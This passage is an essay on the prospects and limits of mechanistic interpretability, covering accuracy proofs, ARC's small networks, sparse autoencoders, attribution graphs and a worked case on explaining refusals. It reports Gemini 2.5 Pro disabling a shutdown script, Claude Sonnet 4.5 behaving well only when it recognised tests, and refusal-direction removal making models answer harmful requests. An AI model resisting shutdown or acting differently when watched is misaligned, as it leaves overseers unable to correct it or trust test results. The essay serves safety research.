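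Their networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so one can prove a network's accuracy by trying them all, without understanding how the network works. Doing this for 151 networks gave an average accuracy of 99.92% and took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network.

The network gives each number more than three times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The largest number usually gets most of the attention, so the network outputs it. This explanation lets us check the attention step and the copying step separately. We need to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other at a time, because the worst of these cases covers the rest. Such a proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than trying every input, and guarantees an accuracy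 of at least 95.3% on average.

Shorter proofs used more of the explanation. One took about two million operations but guaranteed only 70% accuracy. The networks were right 99.9% of the time, so the 30-point gap measures what the explanation didn't capture. The researchers could see small leftover numbers in the weights that looked like noise, but a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. If a hundred of them can each shift a score by 0.1 in a random direction, they will typically shift it by about 1 in total, but the proof has to allow for 10. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as networks gain more parts, and consider it a key challenge for the method.

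Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss these proofs as a test of explanations in general. A more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee, and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. The test has already helped with one disagreement. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the work on clocks to other mathematical operations, such as combining two shuffles of five cards. A second team studied networks trained on the same kind of task and explained them differently. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed. Both had looked convincing, but neither gave a useful guarantee, which showed that they were incomplete. With their own explanation, Wu and colleagues could prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on the five-card task, in a third of the time it took to try every input.

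### Networks with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a still stricter standard and has trouble meeting it even for networks far smaller than the one that adds. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The researchers have spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second largest.

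| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partly understood |

ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of how well it performs, worked out from the weights without generalising from examples. ARC counts, in bits, the surprising facts about the weights that had to be checked to produce the estimate, and adds any surprise that remains in the result. The explanation is complete if this total is no more than the amount of selection training did in picking these weights over others.

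In the 10-parameter network, for example, the output is the difference between two multiples of the inputs, with different multiples in different regions. Noting the signs and rough sizes of the weights took 14 bits. Checking which multiple was larger in four of the regions took 4 more. In the other two regions, the multiples had to be equal to within about one part in 2,000, which took 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training had to do. The estimated error rate, 1 in 13,000, was very close to the real one, and the researchers could write by hand a similar network that is never wrong.

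The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, and the researchers made good progress in understanding five of them. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others track what the largest would be without one particular earlier number. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, because leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. Using this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one.

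But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to anything in their handmade version. They understood the task well enough to outperform the network, but they could not explain how the network did it.

People who read about the puzzle online soon added to this. One found that the activity of four neurons depends mainly on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network's memory follows a spiral over time, and that the final layer reads a position from how far round the spiral the memory is. Blanking out every number except the largest two raised the accuracy to 100%. Most of these are patterns people noticed while running the network, whereas ARC wants an estimate that follows from the weights.

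ARC has since made more progress with untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's best methods sometimes match the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. They can also estimate the chance of some outputs so rare that sampling would almost certainly miss them. These methods assume that activity in the network roughly follows a bell curve, and they track only the simplest departures from it. Training can make particular complicated departures matter a great deal, and nobody yet knows how to identify which ones to track. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes a public contest to improve such methods, which closes on 17 October 2026 and still uses random networks. ARC says that designing good methods of this kind for trained networks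 is challenging "even for tiny models".

How bad this looks depends on the standard for understanding. By Crook and Kästner's definition, which requires rough predictions and some control, people understand the 432-parameter network fairly well. ARC wants much more because it hopes to predict rare disasters that no test would reveal. It also points out that large language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who fully understood one could explain how it does them.

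Another small network may have had no neat procedure to find. In 2023 Stephen Casper trained a transformer to label points according to a secret rule and challenged people to recover the rule from the network. The solvers never found it, but *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* reports that he marked the puzzle as solved, with an asterisk, because they had made a strong case that looking for the rule would be hopeless. The network seemed to label each point by comparing it with nearby points from its training data. If so, the rule existed only in Casper's program, and no tool could have found it in the network.

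### Dictionaries for large models

A large language model has too many weights for anyone to analyse one by one. Its neurons are also hard to interpret. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, explain that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things because the model represents more features than it has neurons. Researchers therefore treat a feature as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of activity across many neurons, and need a way to find the right directions.

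From 2023 the most popular way was the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It takes the activity at one point in the model, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers x, and calculates a much longer list,

f = max(0, Wx + b),

in which most entries should be zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f. Each entry in f that isn't zero adds a fixed direction of its own, in proportion to its size. If x̂ is the rebuilt activity, training minimises

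|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Ideally, each entry stands for one feature, so the list works like a dictionary. Researchers work out what an entry means by reading the texts on which it is most active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude came from such a dictionary.

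However, the dictionaries are incomplete. In 2024 Anthropic trained three of them on the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet's middle layer, the largest with 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained at this one layer. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active.

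OpenAI measured the loss more practically, by its effect on the model's predictions. Its researchers trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activity in place of the original. Its predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Vaintrob's comparison of Llama with a simple table suggests that even a small loss of accuracy in predicting text can matter a great deal.

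Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the dictionaries helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of prompt absent from the detector's training data. The team compared a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, with detectors that could use only the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new types of prompt, and the dictionary-based detectors did worse. Training the autoencoder specifically on chat data closed only about half the gap. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. It still thought them useful for some purposes, but suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

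This result is little evidence about whether models are explainable. Harmful intent is a concept that people already have, and the probe showed that the model's activity contained information about it in a simple form. The failure was in the dictionary, which lost some of that information. The test was also somewhat unfavourable to dictionaries, because their main attraction is that they might find features nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can find only what researchers have already labelled.

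### Tracing one answer at a time

A list of features doesn't explain how a model uses them. In March 2025 Anthropic described a method for tracing how features lead to a particular answer. The researchers first trained a set of features both to describe the activity of the neurons in every layer and to imitate what those neurons do. They then ran the model on one prompt and kept its pattern of attention fixed, so that each active feature affected later ones through simple addition. This let them calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph. The researchers deleted its weak links, grouped similar features by hand, and then tested the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

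For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output "Sacramento". For a prompt about the sum 36 + 59, one path computed the approximate size of the answer and another computed its last digit, 5, which together gave 95.

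The researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the imitation features replaced the model's own neurons, the next token matched the original model's in about half of cases. Even on short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation. A person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

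A success rate of a quarter is hard to interpret, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying. But some of the failures have known causes. Because the method keeps attention fixed, the graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which is the interesting part for some prompts. Activity that no feature captures appears in the graph as unexplained errors. Both are defects in the method that researchers can work on.

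In later work at Anthropic, a messy graph turned out to describe a simple mechanism. In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model has to keep count of the characters on the current line and compare the count with the usual length. In a dictionary, the count appears as a series of separate features, each active over a certain range of counts, with many connections between them. Looking at the shape of all this activity, the researchers found that the counts lie in order along a curve that twists through a few dimensions. The line length lies along a similar curve, and attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that they align when the line is nearly full. The dictionary description is long because it divides the curve into pieces, and someone who had seen only the graph might have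 concluded that the mechanism was hopelessly complicated.

These are still explanations of small parts of large models. In *Returning to ARC*, written in the summer of 2026, the centre's executive director says he could measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but could not predict that rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks explaining GPT-5.6 is possible in principle, because it differs from other computations only in being far more complex, but he is less sure that anyone can do it in practice. His plan requires that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it, and he puts the chance of this below 50%.

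### A dead fish and a random network

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the false positives expected by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that research on networks has the same problem, and gives a small demonstration using BERT, an older language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. This network had learned nothing, including how to tell whether a film review was favourable. The paper reports running 300 sentences from reviews through it and looking for activity that varied with the writer's opinion. Several measurements passed the usual statistical test, and a simple probe predicted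 the opinion better than chance.

The first effect is due to chance, and a standard correction removes it. The probe succeeds because a random network scrambles its input without destroying it. Sentences containing "terrible" and "wonderful" therefore produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The network itself doesn't use this information, just as Millière and Buckner's pond doesn't use the information it carries.

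*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar findings for other methods. Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers have produced features that looked meaningful, and researchers have even found circuits in random networks. Researchers can guard against this by also running every analysis on random networks of the same design. If the real network gives a clearer result than each of 20 random ones, the probability that this happened by luck is below 5%. Such comparisons take little compute, so this part of the problem should be solvable.

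### Eighty-five circuits for two lights

Another problem would remain even with perfect statistics. Several explanations may fit the same network equally well.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) trained networks on simple logical rules, including "exactly one of two inputs is on", the rule from the example of the two lights. The networks were small enough to check every possible explanation of a given kind. In one network trained on this rule, the paper found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a set of logical steps, such as "and" and "or", in more than 500 valid ways on average. The paper also started from possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. Several algorithms matched, and a single algorithm could match in several places.

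Some of this variety comes from redundancy. If two lamps light a room and either is bright enough to read by, an investigator looking for the smallest set of lamps that keeps the room readable will find two answers, and no further measurement will single one out as correct. Large networks have redundancy too. When researchers switch off one part, the behaviour sometimes hardly changes because another part compensates.

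The various readings of a circuit have a different source, as a network for the two lights can show. Suppose one neuron's activity equals the number of lights that are on (0, 1 or 2), and a second neuron's activity is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The output is the first value minus twice the second, and anything above one half counts as "yes". One researcher says that the first neuron counts the lights, and another says that it detects whether at least one is on. Both predict every answer correctly, and both will still be right if someone transplants either neuron's activity from one input to another and checks only whether the answer is yes or no. Only the exact output can settle the matter. When the second neuron is at 0, an activity of 2 in the first gives an output of 2 and an activity of 1 gives an output of 1, but the second researcher's account treats those two cases as the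 same.

Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when researchers have complete freedom in matching a network to an algorithm. To test a proposed match, researchers commonly run the network on two inputs and copy the activity that supposedly represents one step of the algorithm from the first run into the second. If the match is right, the network's answer should change as the algorithm predicts. This test requires a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps. Researchers usually restrict the translation to be linear, which roughly means it can only rotate and stretch the activity, though the definition of a match doesn't include this restriction.

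Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation can be any function at all, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also showed this in practice, using language models with random weights and the task of working out who receives something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The random models could not do the task, but with a flexible enough translation they still passed the transplant test 100% of the time. A sufficiently complicated translation can supply the algorithm itself, even when the network doesn't contain it.

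### Is there one true explanation?

Some researchers conclude from such results that no explanation of a network is uniquely correct, and that people should judge explanations by how useful they are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes roughly this view. There is a fact about which explanation does best only after researchers choose which questions it must answer, what form it may take and how to score it, and for many common choices, more than one explanation ties for best.

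Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, require an explanation to match the network's real parts and steps, which rules out many rival explanations. A circuit that works when researchers switch off everything else may describe a smaller network they have created, and may leave out things the whole network does. An explanation that needs an enormous translation also doesn't describe steps in the network. When explanations are still tied, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend choosing between them by the qualities scientists look for in any theory, such as simplicity and precision.

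These virtues don't always single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many of the circuits in Méloux and colleagues' experiments are both accurate and as small as possible. It also describes a case in which two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other, so any fair standard has to rate them equally.

Neither point much weakens the idea that there is a single truth about the network. The full truth about the room is that there are two lamps and either is enough. Similarly, the 85 circuits conflict only if each is presented as the one circuit responsible. A complete account of the network would include which sets of parts suffice and how they overlap. It would be longer than a description of any one circuit, and for a large network it might be much too long. So Ayonrinde and Jaburi can still hold that there is a single true explanation,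 but they may have to accept a less simple one.

The two readings of the neuron are also compatible, since "counts the lights" and "detects at least one light" are both true and the first is just more detailed. But some rival algorithms do contradict each other, as the clock and the pizza do, and then researchers need an experiment to tell which one a network uses. For the clock and the pizza, they can test pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The network's confidence in its answer drops on these pairs if it uses the pizza, but not if it uses the clock.

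### Poor tools and poor questions

Sutter and colleagues' proof comes closest to showing a limit in principle. If any translation is allowed, the test gives the same result for every network, and more computing power doesn't change that. But this is a limit of the test, and a researcher can avoid it by restricting the translation, provided she has independent grounds for the restriction. Linear translations have worked well in many cases, though the curved representation of counts in Claude suggests that they won't always be enough.

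Better tools also can't answer the question "which circuit produces this behaviour?" if several circuits do, because there is no single circuit to find. Researchers aren't missing any knowledge in that case, and they can ask about all of the circuits instead. The proofs about how long it takes to find the smallest circuit are more troubling, because they apply to a question that does have an answer.

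The 432-parameter network is the most puzzling failure. Its weights would fit on a page and a child could do its task, so neither length nor strangeness seems to be the obstacle. Researchers can run any experiment on it in a fraction of a second. Few people have tried to explain it, so they may just need more time. But the remaining neurons may also lack separate functions. Training rewarded correct answers, not an orderly method, so these neurons may mostly correct one another's errors in ways that follow no general plan. If so, an account of them that met ARC's standard might be no simpler than the weights. That would be a limit in principle, but only for that standard of accuracy, and the handmade network would still be a good explanation of how to solve the task.

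ARC's difficulty is also a warning about scale, because a model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger than this network. A larger model isn't necessarily harder to explain in every respect, since Anthropic could follow the step from Dallas to Austin in a model far larger than any in ARC's collection. But following one step is much easier than accounting for everything a model does, which nobody has done for any trained network much larger than the one that adds.

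In the cases that researchers have explained well, they found familiar things, such as trigonometry, copying, comparing and looking up facts. This is weak evidence against alien concepts, since researchers chose most of these tasks because they already knew a good way to do them, and they published the graphs that made sense to them. If a large model does rely on concepts that people can't grasp, they are most likely to be in the part that the dictionaries fail to rebuild, or among the entries whose examples have nothing obvious in common. The part that isn't rebuilt may also be noise, or ordinary features too rare to have an entry. As long as researchers identify features by reading examples and recognising what they share, they will have trouble telling an alien concept from a meaningless one.

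## How should the possibility of such limits affect interpretability research?

Researchers have to choose what to work on without knowing whether the unexplained parts of a large model contain noise, rare features or concepts that nobody can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if people can understand at least most of what matters in a network, which is the weak version of explanatory optimism. If someone disproved this, they say, researchers should consider redirecting their work, because mechanistic interpretability might then be a poor way to make AI safe.

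### Does the research need optimism?

It can be reasonable to attempt something without believing that it is possible. A mountain rescue team can save someone only if there is a survivor, but a reasonable chance that there is one is enough to justify setting out. How large that chance must be depends on the value of a rescue and the effort and risk of the search.

The success of interpretability research doesn't depend entirely on the weak principle either, because the principle is about most important behaviour, while researchers usually study one behaviour at a time. If people could understand only 30% of what matters in a model, the weak principle would be false, but the 30% might include how the model decides to refuse a request, which would be useful to explain. If people could understand 95%, the principle would be true, but the other 5% might include a rare condition under which the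 model sabotages its users' work.

How much a proof of such limits should change interpretability research depends on what it proves. A proof that some possible network contains alien concepts would be little reason to stop studying ordinary networks. But if there were strong evidence that whether a language model deceives someone usually depends on such concepts, researchers would have a good reason to look for other ways to make models safe.

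Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a paper that Ayonrinde co-wrote, make use of optimism without assuming that it is true. They divide the cost of explaining a network into two parts, both in bits. One is the length of a description of the network's parts and how they connect. The other is the cost of explaining to a person what those parts do. Researchers can often rewrite a network as an arrangement of simpler parts that computes the same thing, but the new parts may mean less to people. By this measure, a rewrite improves the explanation only if

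reduction in the length of the description ≥ increase in the cost of interpreting the parts.

A rewrite that saves 1,000 bits of description improves an explanation if it adds 300 bits of interpretation, but makes it worse if it adds 1,500.

A computer can calculate the first cost, but the second depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues therefore suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of networks that researchers expect people to understand, such as those with few connections. If the code ranks networks in the same order as people would by ease of understanding, every rewrite that shortens the description also improves the explanation. This result is conditional, so it holds even if optimism is false.

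Gauderis and colleagues add that anyone who doesn't believe in optimism can treat it as a pragmatic hope. A simple code for describing networks shows why a mistaken hope can do little harm. The first bit records whether a network is of the expected kind. If it is, the rest of the description uses a special short code, and otherwise it uses the ordinary code. This may save millions of bits if the hope is right and adds only one bit if it is wrong.

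Researchers may spend years on a mistaken hope, so they can lose much more than one bit. They also can't tell whether a code matches what people find easy without testing it on people. Gauderis and colleagues say that if a network has no simpler interpretation, the absence of a successful rewrite will indicate this. But researchers can observe only that they haven't found a rewrite, and in general they can't prove that none exists. Still, the paper supports the weaker view that researchers can hope a network is explainable and test that hope on one network at a time, without committing to a claim about all networks.

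### What the competing strategies assume

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the attempt to understand networks completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He grants that this "might not even be possible" but thinks the potential benefits justify trying. One of his reasons is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so an honest model and one that is pretending may give the same answers in every test. Gao compares behavioural experiments to finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, with which programmers often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from present ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

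Gao thinks researchers can measure their progress. One test replaces a feature's activity with the activity predicted by its written explanation, then checks whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. But the explanations are getting simpler. A well-known circuit from 2022 had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI trained those models to be easy to explain. He hopes the same approach could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

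One commenter on Gao's post argues that no person can fully understand a model, because it absorbs more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. The commenter adds that looking up the relevant details for each question wouldn't be enough, because to be certain of an answer, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that overturns it. This is probably true of most interesting questions, but not all. For example, an engineer might prove from the last layer alone that a swear word will never be the model's top-ranked next word. Complete reverse-engineering is still the strategy most vulnerable to such limits, because it fails if any large part of a network has no structure that people can follow.

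Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who explained the network that adds numbers, once had similar ambitions. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says they can't rule out that it will work with time and investment. The team recommends picking a task on today's models that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and judging every method by how well it does on that task.

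The team's main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. The researchers found a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this while understanding very little of what was going on in the model. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

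The model might not misbehave 8% of the time in real use, since subtracting the direction may have had side effects. Subtracting several other directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests, but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Still, the experiment showed that the 0% figure is unreliable. Work of this kind assumes very little about limits and could succeed even if most of the model were unexplainable. But it assumes that methods that work on today's models will work on later ones, which Gao doubts.

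Hendrycks and Hiscott also think researchers can do without most of the detail, though for a different reason. Their AI Frontiers essay points out that a model often behaves much as before when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the components matters more than any one of them. It reports that Hendrycks and his colleagues have used patterns of activity across many neurons to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. This top-down strategy assumes that high-level regularities exist even if the details follow no pattern.

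*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that studying a network's mechanisms is compatible with studying it at a high level. Biologists find mechanisms in organs, cells and molecules, and no level is more mechanistic than the others. Likewise, a pattern across thousands of neurons can be part of a mechanism, and supporters of the two approaches disagree mainly about where to start. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does, which may mean using different divisions for different purposes.

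Researchers can also try to train networks that are easier to explain, as OpenAI did. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) describes a future in which engineers design a model's internal mechanisms. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason for optimism, but it admits that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will ultimately be able to explain.

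This strategy assumes that networks are hard to explain because of how people train them now, not because of the tasks they perform. That is plausible for a rule about quotation marks. But Suzuki and Wang's result means that if a network performs well on a complex task, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful, however carefully the network was designed. Expense is the more immediate problem. Nanda's team sees no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough to use on the most capable models.

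The remaining strategy is to rely on tests of behaviour. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), Daniel Tan wrote that after six months of work on circuits, he had found model internals too messy for the available theories. He also noted that companies were surrounding their models with tools and other software, which the study of a single network leaves out. He compared behavioural work to inoculation, which doctors practised long before the germ theory of disease.

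Nanda's team had a success of this kind with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

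Behavioural testing can be done even on a network that can't be explained, but it has its own limits. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. Looking inside that model helped to expose the problem.

The strategies would fail under different conditions. If the details of networks follow no general plan, attempts to reverse-engineer existing models completely will fail, but top-down study may still work. If networks rely on alien concepts, a detector for harmful intent may still work, because people already have that concept, but researchers will have trouble finding dangers they haven't thought of. If a behaviour is hidden in a network in the way cryptographers have shown to be possible, no efficient examination of the finished weights will find it, and researchers would have to study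 or change the training. Since nobody knows which of these limits apply to large models, it makes sense for different groups to pursue different strategies.

### Too complex, or explainable in principle

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could understand what went on inside neural networks. He has an interest in telling the story this way, because his company has invested heavily in interpretability. But the procedure by which a network adds numbers turned out to be a few lines of trigonometry, and someone who accepted the conventional wisdom would have had no reason to look for it, which is the mistake Dennett warned about.

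Hendrycks and Hiscott write of mechanistic interpretability that "we should assume it will not work out". This is sensible advice for a government deciding whether to rely on future interpretability tools, but if researchers followed it, they could make it true by abandoning the work. Hendrycks and Hiscott point to more than a decade of disappointing results, but Goodfire guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time, and so few people could easily have missed something.

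A field can also abandon a question without anyone declaring it hopeless. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that asking for results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. The same commenter complained that AI safety researchers seemed to have given up on solving the whole problem. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements. Nanda's team doesn't claim that full understanding is impossible, so Dennett's warning doesn't apply to its argument. The warning could still apply to the result if every other team made the same choice, so it is probably good that Gao and others at OpenAI have not.

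Believing that everything is explainable can also do harm if people treat an explanation that might exist as one they already have. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that progress in the field promises greater assurance about how AI systems will behave. Nanda is more doubtful, and says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he sees no "realistic world" in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

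Suppose a company says it can safely release a model because a detector that reads the model's internal activity would catch any attempt to deceive users. This argument requires that deception leaves a trace in the activity, that the detector recognises the trace, that it still does so in situations unlike the tests, and that someone acts on the alarm. The belief that networks are explainable in principle supports only the first requirement, and the second and third need measurements.

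If the detector catches all 300 cases in a test, the company can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. But the test gives little assurance if real deception looks different. Nanda's team imagines a detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test of such cases but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

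Partial understanding of a model is much more useful for revealing danger than for ruling it out. Anthropic's researchers needed only one direction to discover that a perfect test score was misleading. To show that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive, they would need to know that their explanation left out nothing important, and no current method comes close to establishing this for a large model. Researchers can therefore use interpretability to look for problems long before they can treat finding none as proof that none exist.

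### "This model's refusals cannot be explained"

Most chatbots refuse some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. The table lists three possible meanings of the claim that a model's refusals cannot be explained. Under each one, no one can reach the stated accuracy.

| | Controlling refusals | Predicting refusals | Ruling out exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | a researcher with software | a person who reads a ten-page account | any person or AI system |
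| Question | What activity inside the model makes it refuse? | Which new requests will it refuse? | Will it ever give bomb-making instructions? |
| Accuracy | changing the activity reverses 95% of its decisions | 95% of 1,000 borderline requests | no exceptions among prompts of up to 50 tokens |
| Tools | the model's weights and activity | the same, and a year to write the account | a fixed amount of computing |
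| Grounds for saying no | earlier searches failed | earlier accounts failed | a proof that covers every method |

The version about control is probably false for many models. *Minionese* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the activity of language models that controls refusal. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In the same year, Tan looked for refusal circuits in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and found little of interest. He had also tried dictionaries built from the model before it was trained to refuse, and later work confirmed that such dictionaries miss the refusal direction. It would have been wrong to conclude from his failure that refusals were unexplainable.

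A researcher who doubts this version should therefore repeat the experiment on the model in question, which requires its weights. A customer who can only chat with the model can't do this, so the claim may be true for her, and her next step is to ask for access to the weights.

A researcher could have complete control over whether a model refuses and still not know why it refused a particular request, just as cutting the copper wire in Dennett's story didn't explain the lights. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of refusal correspond to different directions in the model's activity. Yet pushing the activity along any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, both when it should and when it shouldn't. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused.

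*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating what operation a part of a model performs, then working out what should change and what should stay the same when someone interferes with that part. *Minionese* describes a 2025 study of refusals by Zhao and colleagues, which found separate directions in a model's activations for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it. Some tricks that make a model comply affect only the refusal direction, so the model may still represent the request as harmful. An account of refusal with these two steps predicts that a model may either fail to detect harm or detect it and answer anyway.

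To test the account of the model's internals, the researcher could choose 1,000 borderline requests, half of which the model refuses, so that guessing would score about 50%. One group would predict the model's decisions after reading the account, and a second group would do so after reading only examples of the model's past decisions. If both groups did equally well, the account would have added nothing to their ability to predict.

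She would also have to decide which refusals to include, because models refuse for lack of knowledge as well as for safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two kinds using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Both kinds share a main direction, but what the researchers learned from safety refusals carried over to knowledge refusals better than the reverse. The study covered only single questions, so refusals during a long conversation may work differently.

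If readers of the account scored 80%, the researcher should look at the 200 mistakes. If the mistakes had something in common, that would suggest a missing rule, which she could add. If they had nothing in common, and each extra page corrected only a few, the full explanation might be too long to read, and she should build software to search it. If a small network could learn to predict the refusals from a few hundred examples, but people with the same examples and good teachers could not, she would have some reason to suspect an alien concept. A failure to reach 95% shows only a limit in practice, unless there are grounds for thinking that untried methods would fail too.

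Only the third version claims a limit in principle, and repeated failure is no evidence for it. The number of possible prompts wouldn't establish it either, nor would a proof that the problem is hard for networks in general, because this network might be an easy case. The researcher should first search for an exception. If she finds one, she has answered the question, and the next step is to fix the model. If she doesn't, she could look for something in this network's structure that makes a proof possible, or train a model in which every refusal depends on a part small enough to check completely. Until one of these works, the company should put a separate filter on the model's answers and not tell anyone that the model will never give the instructions.
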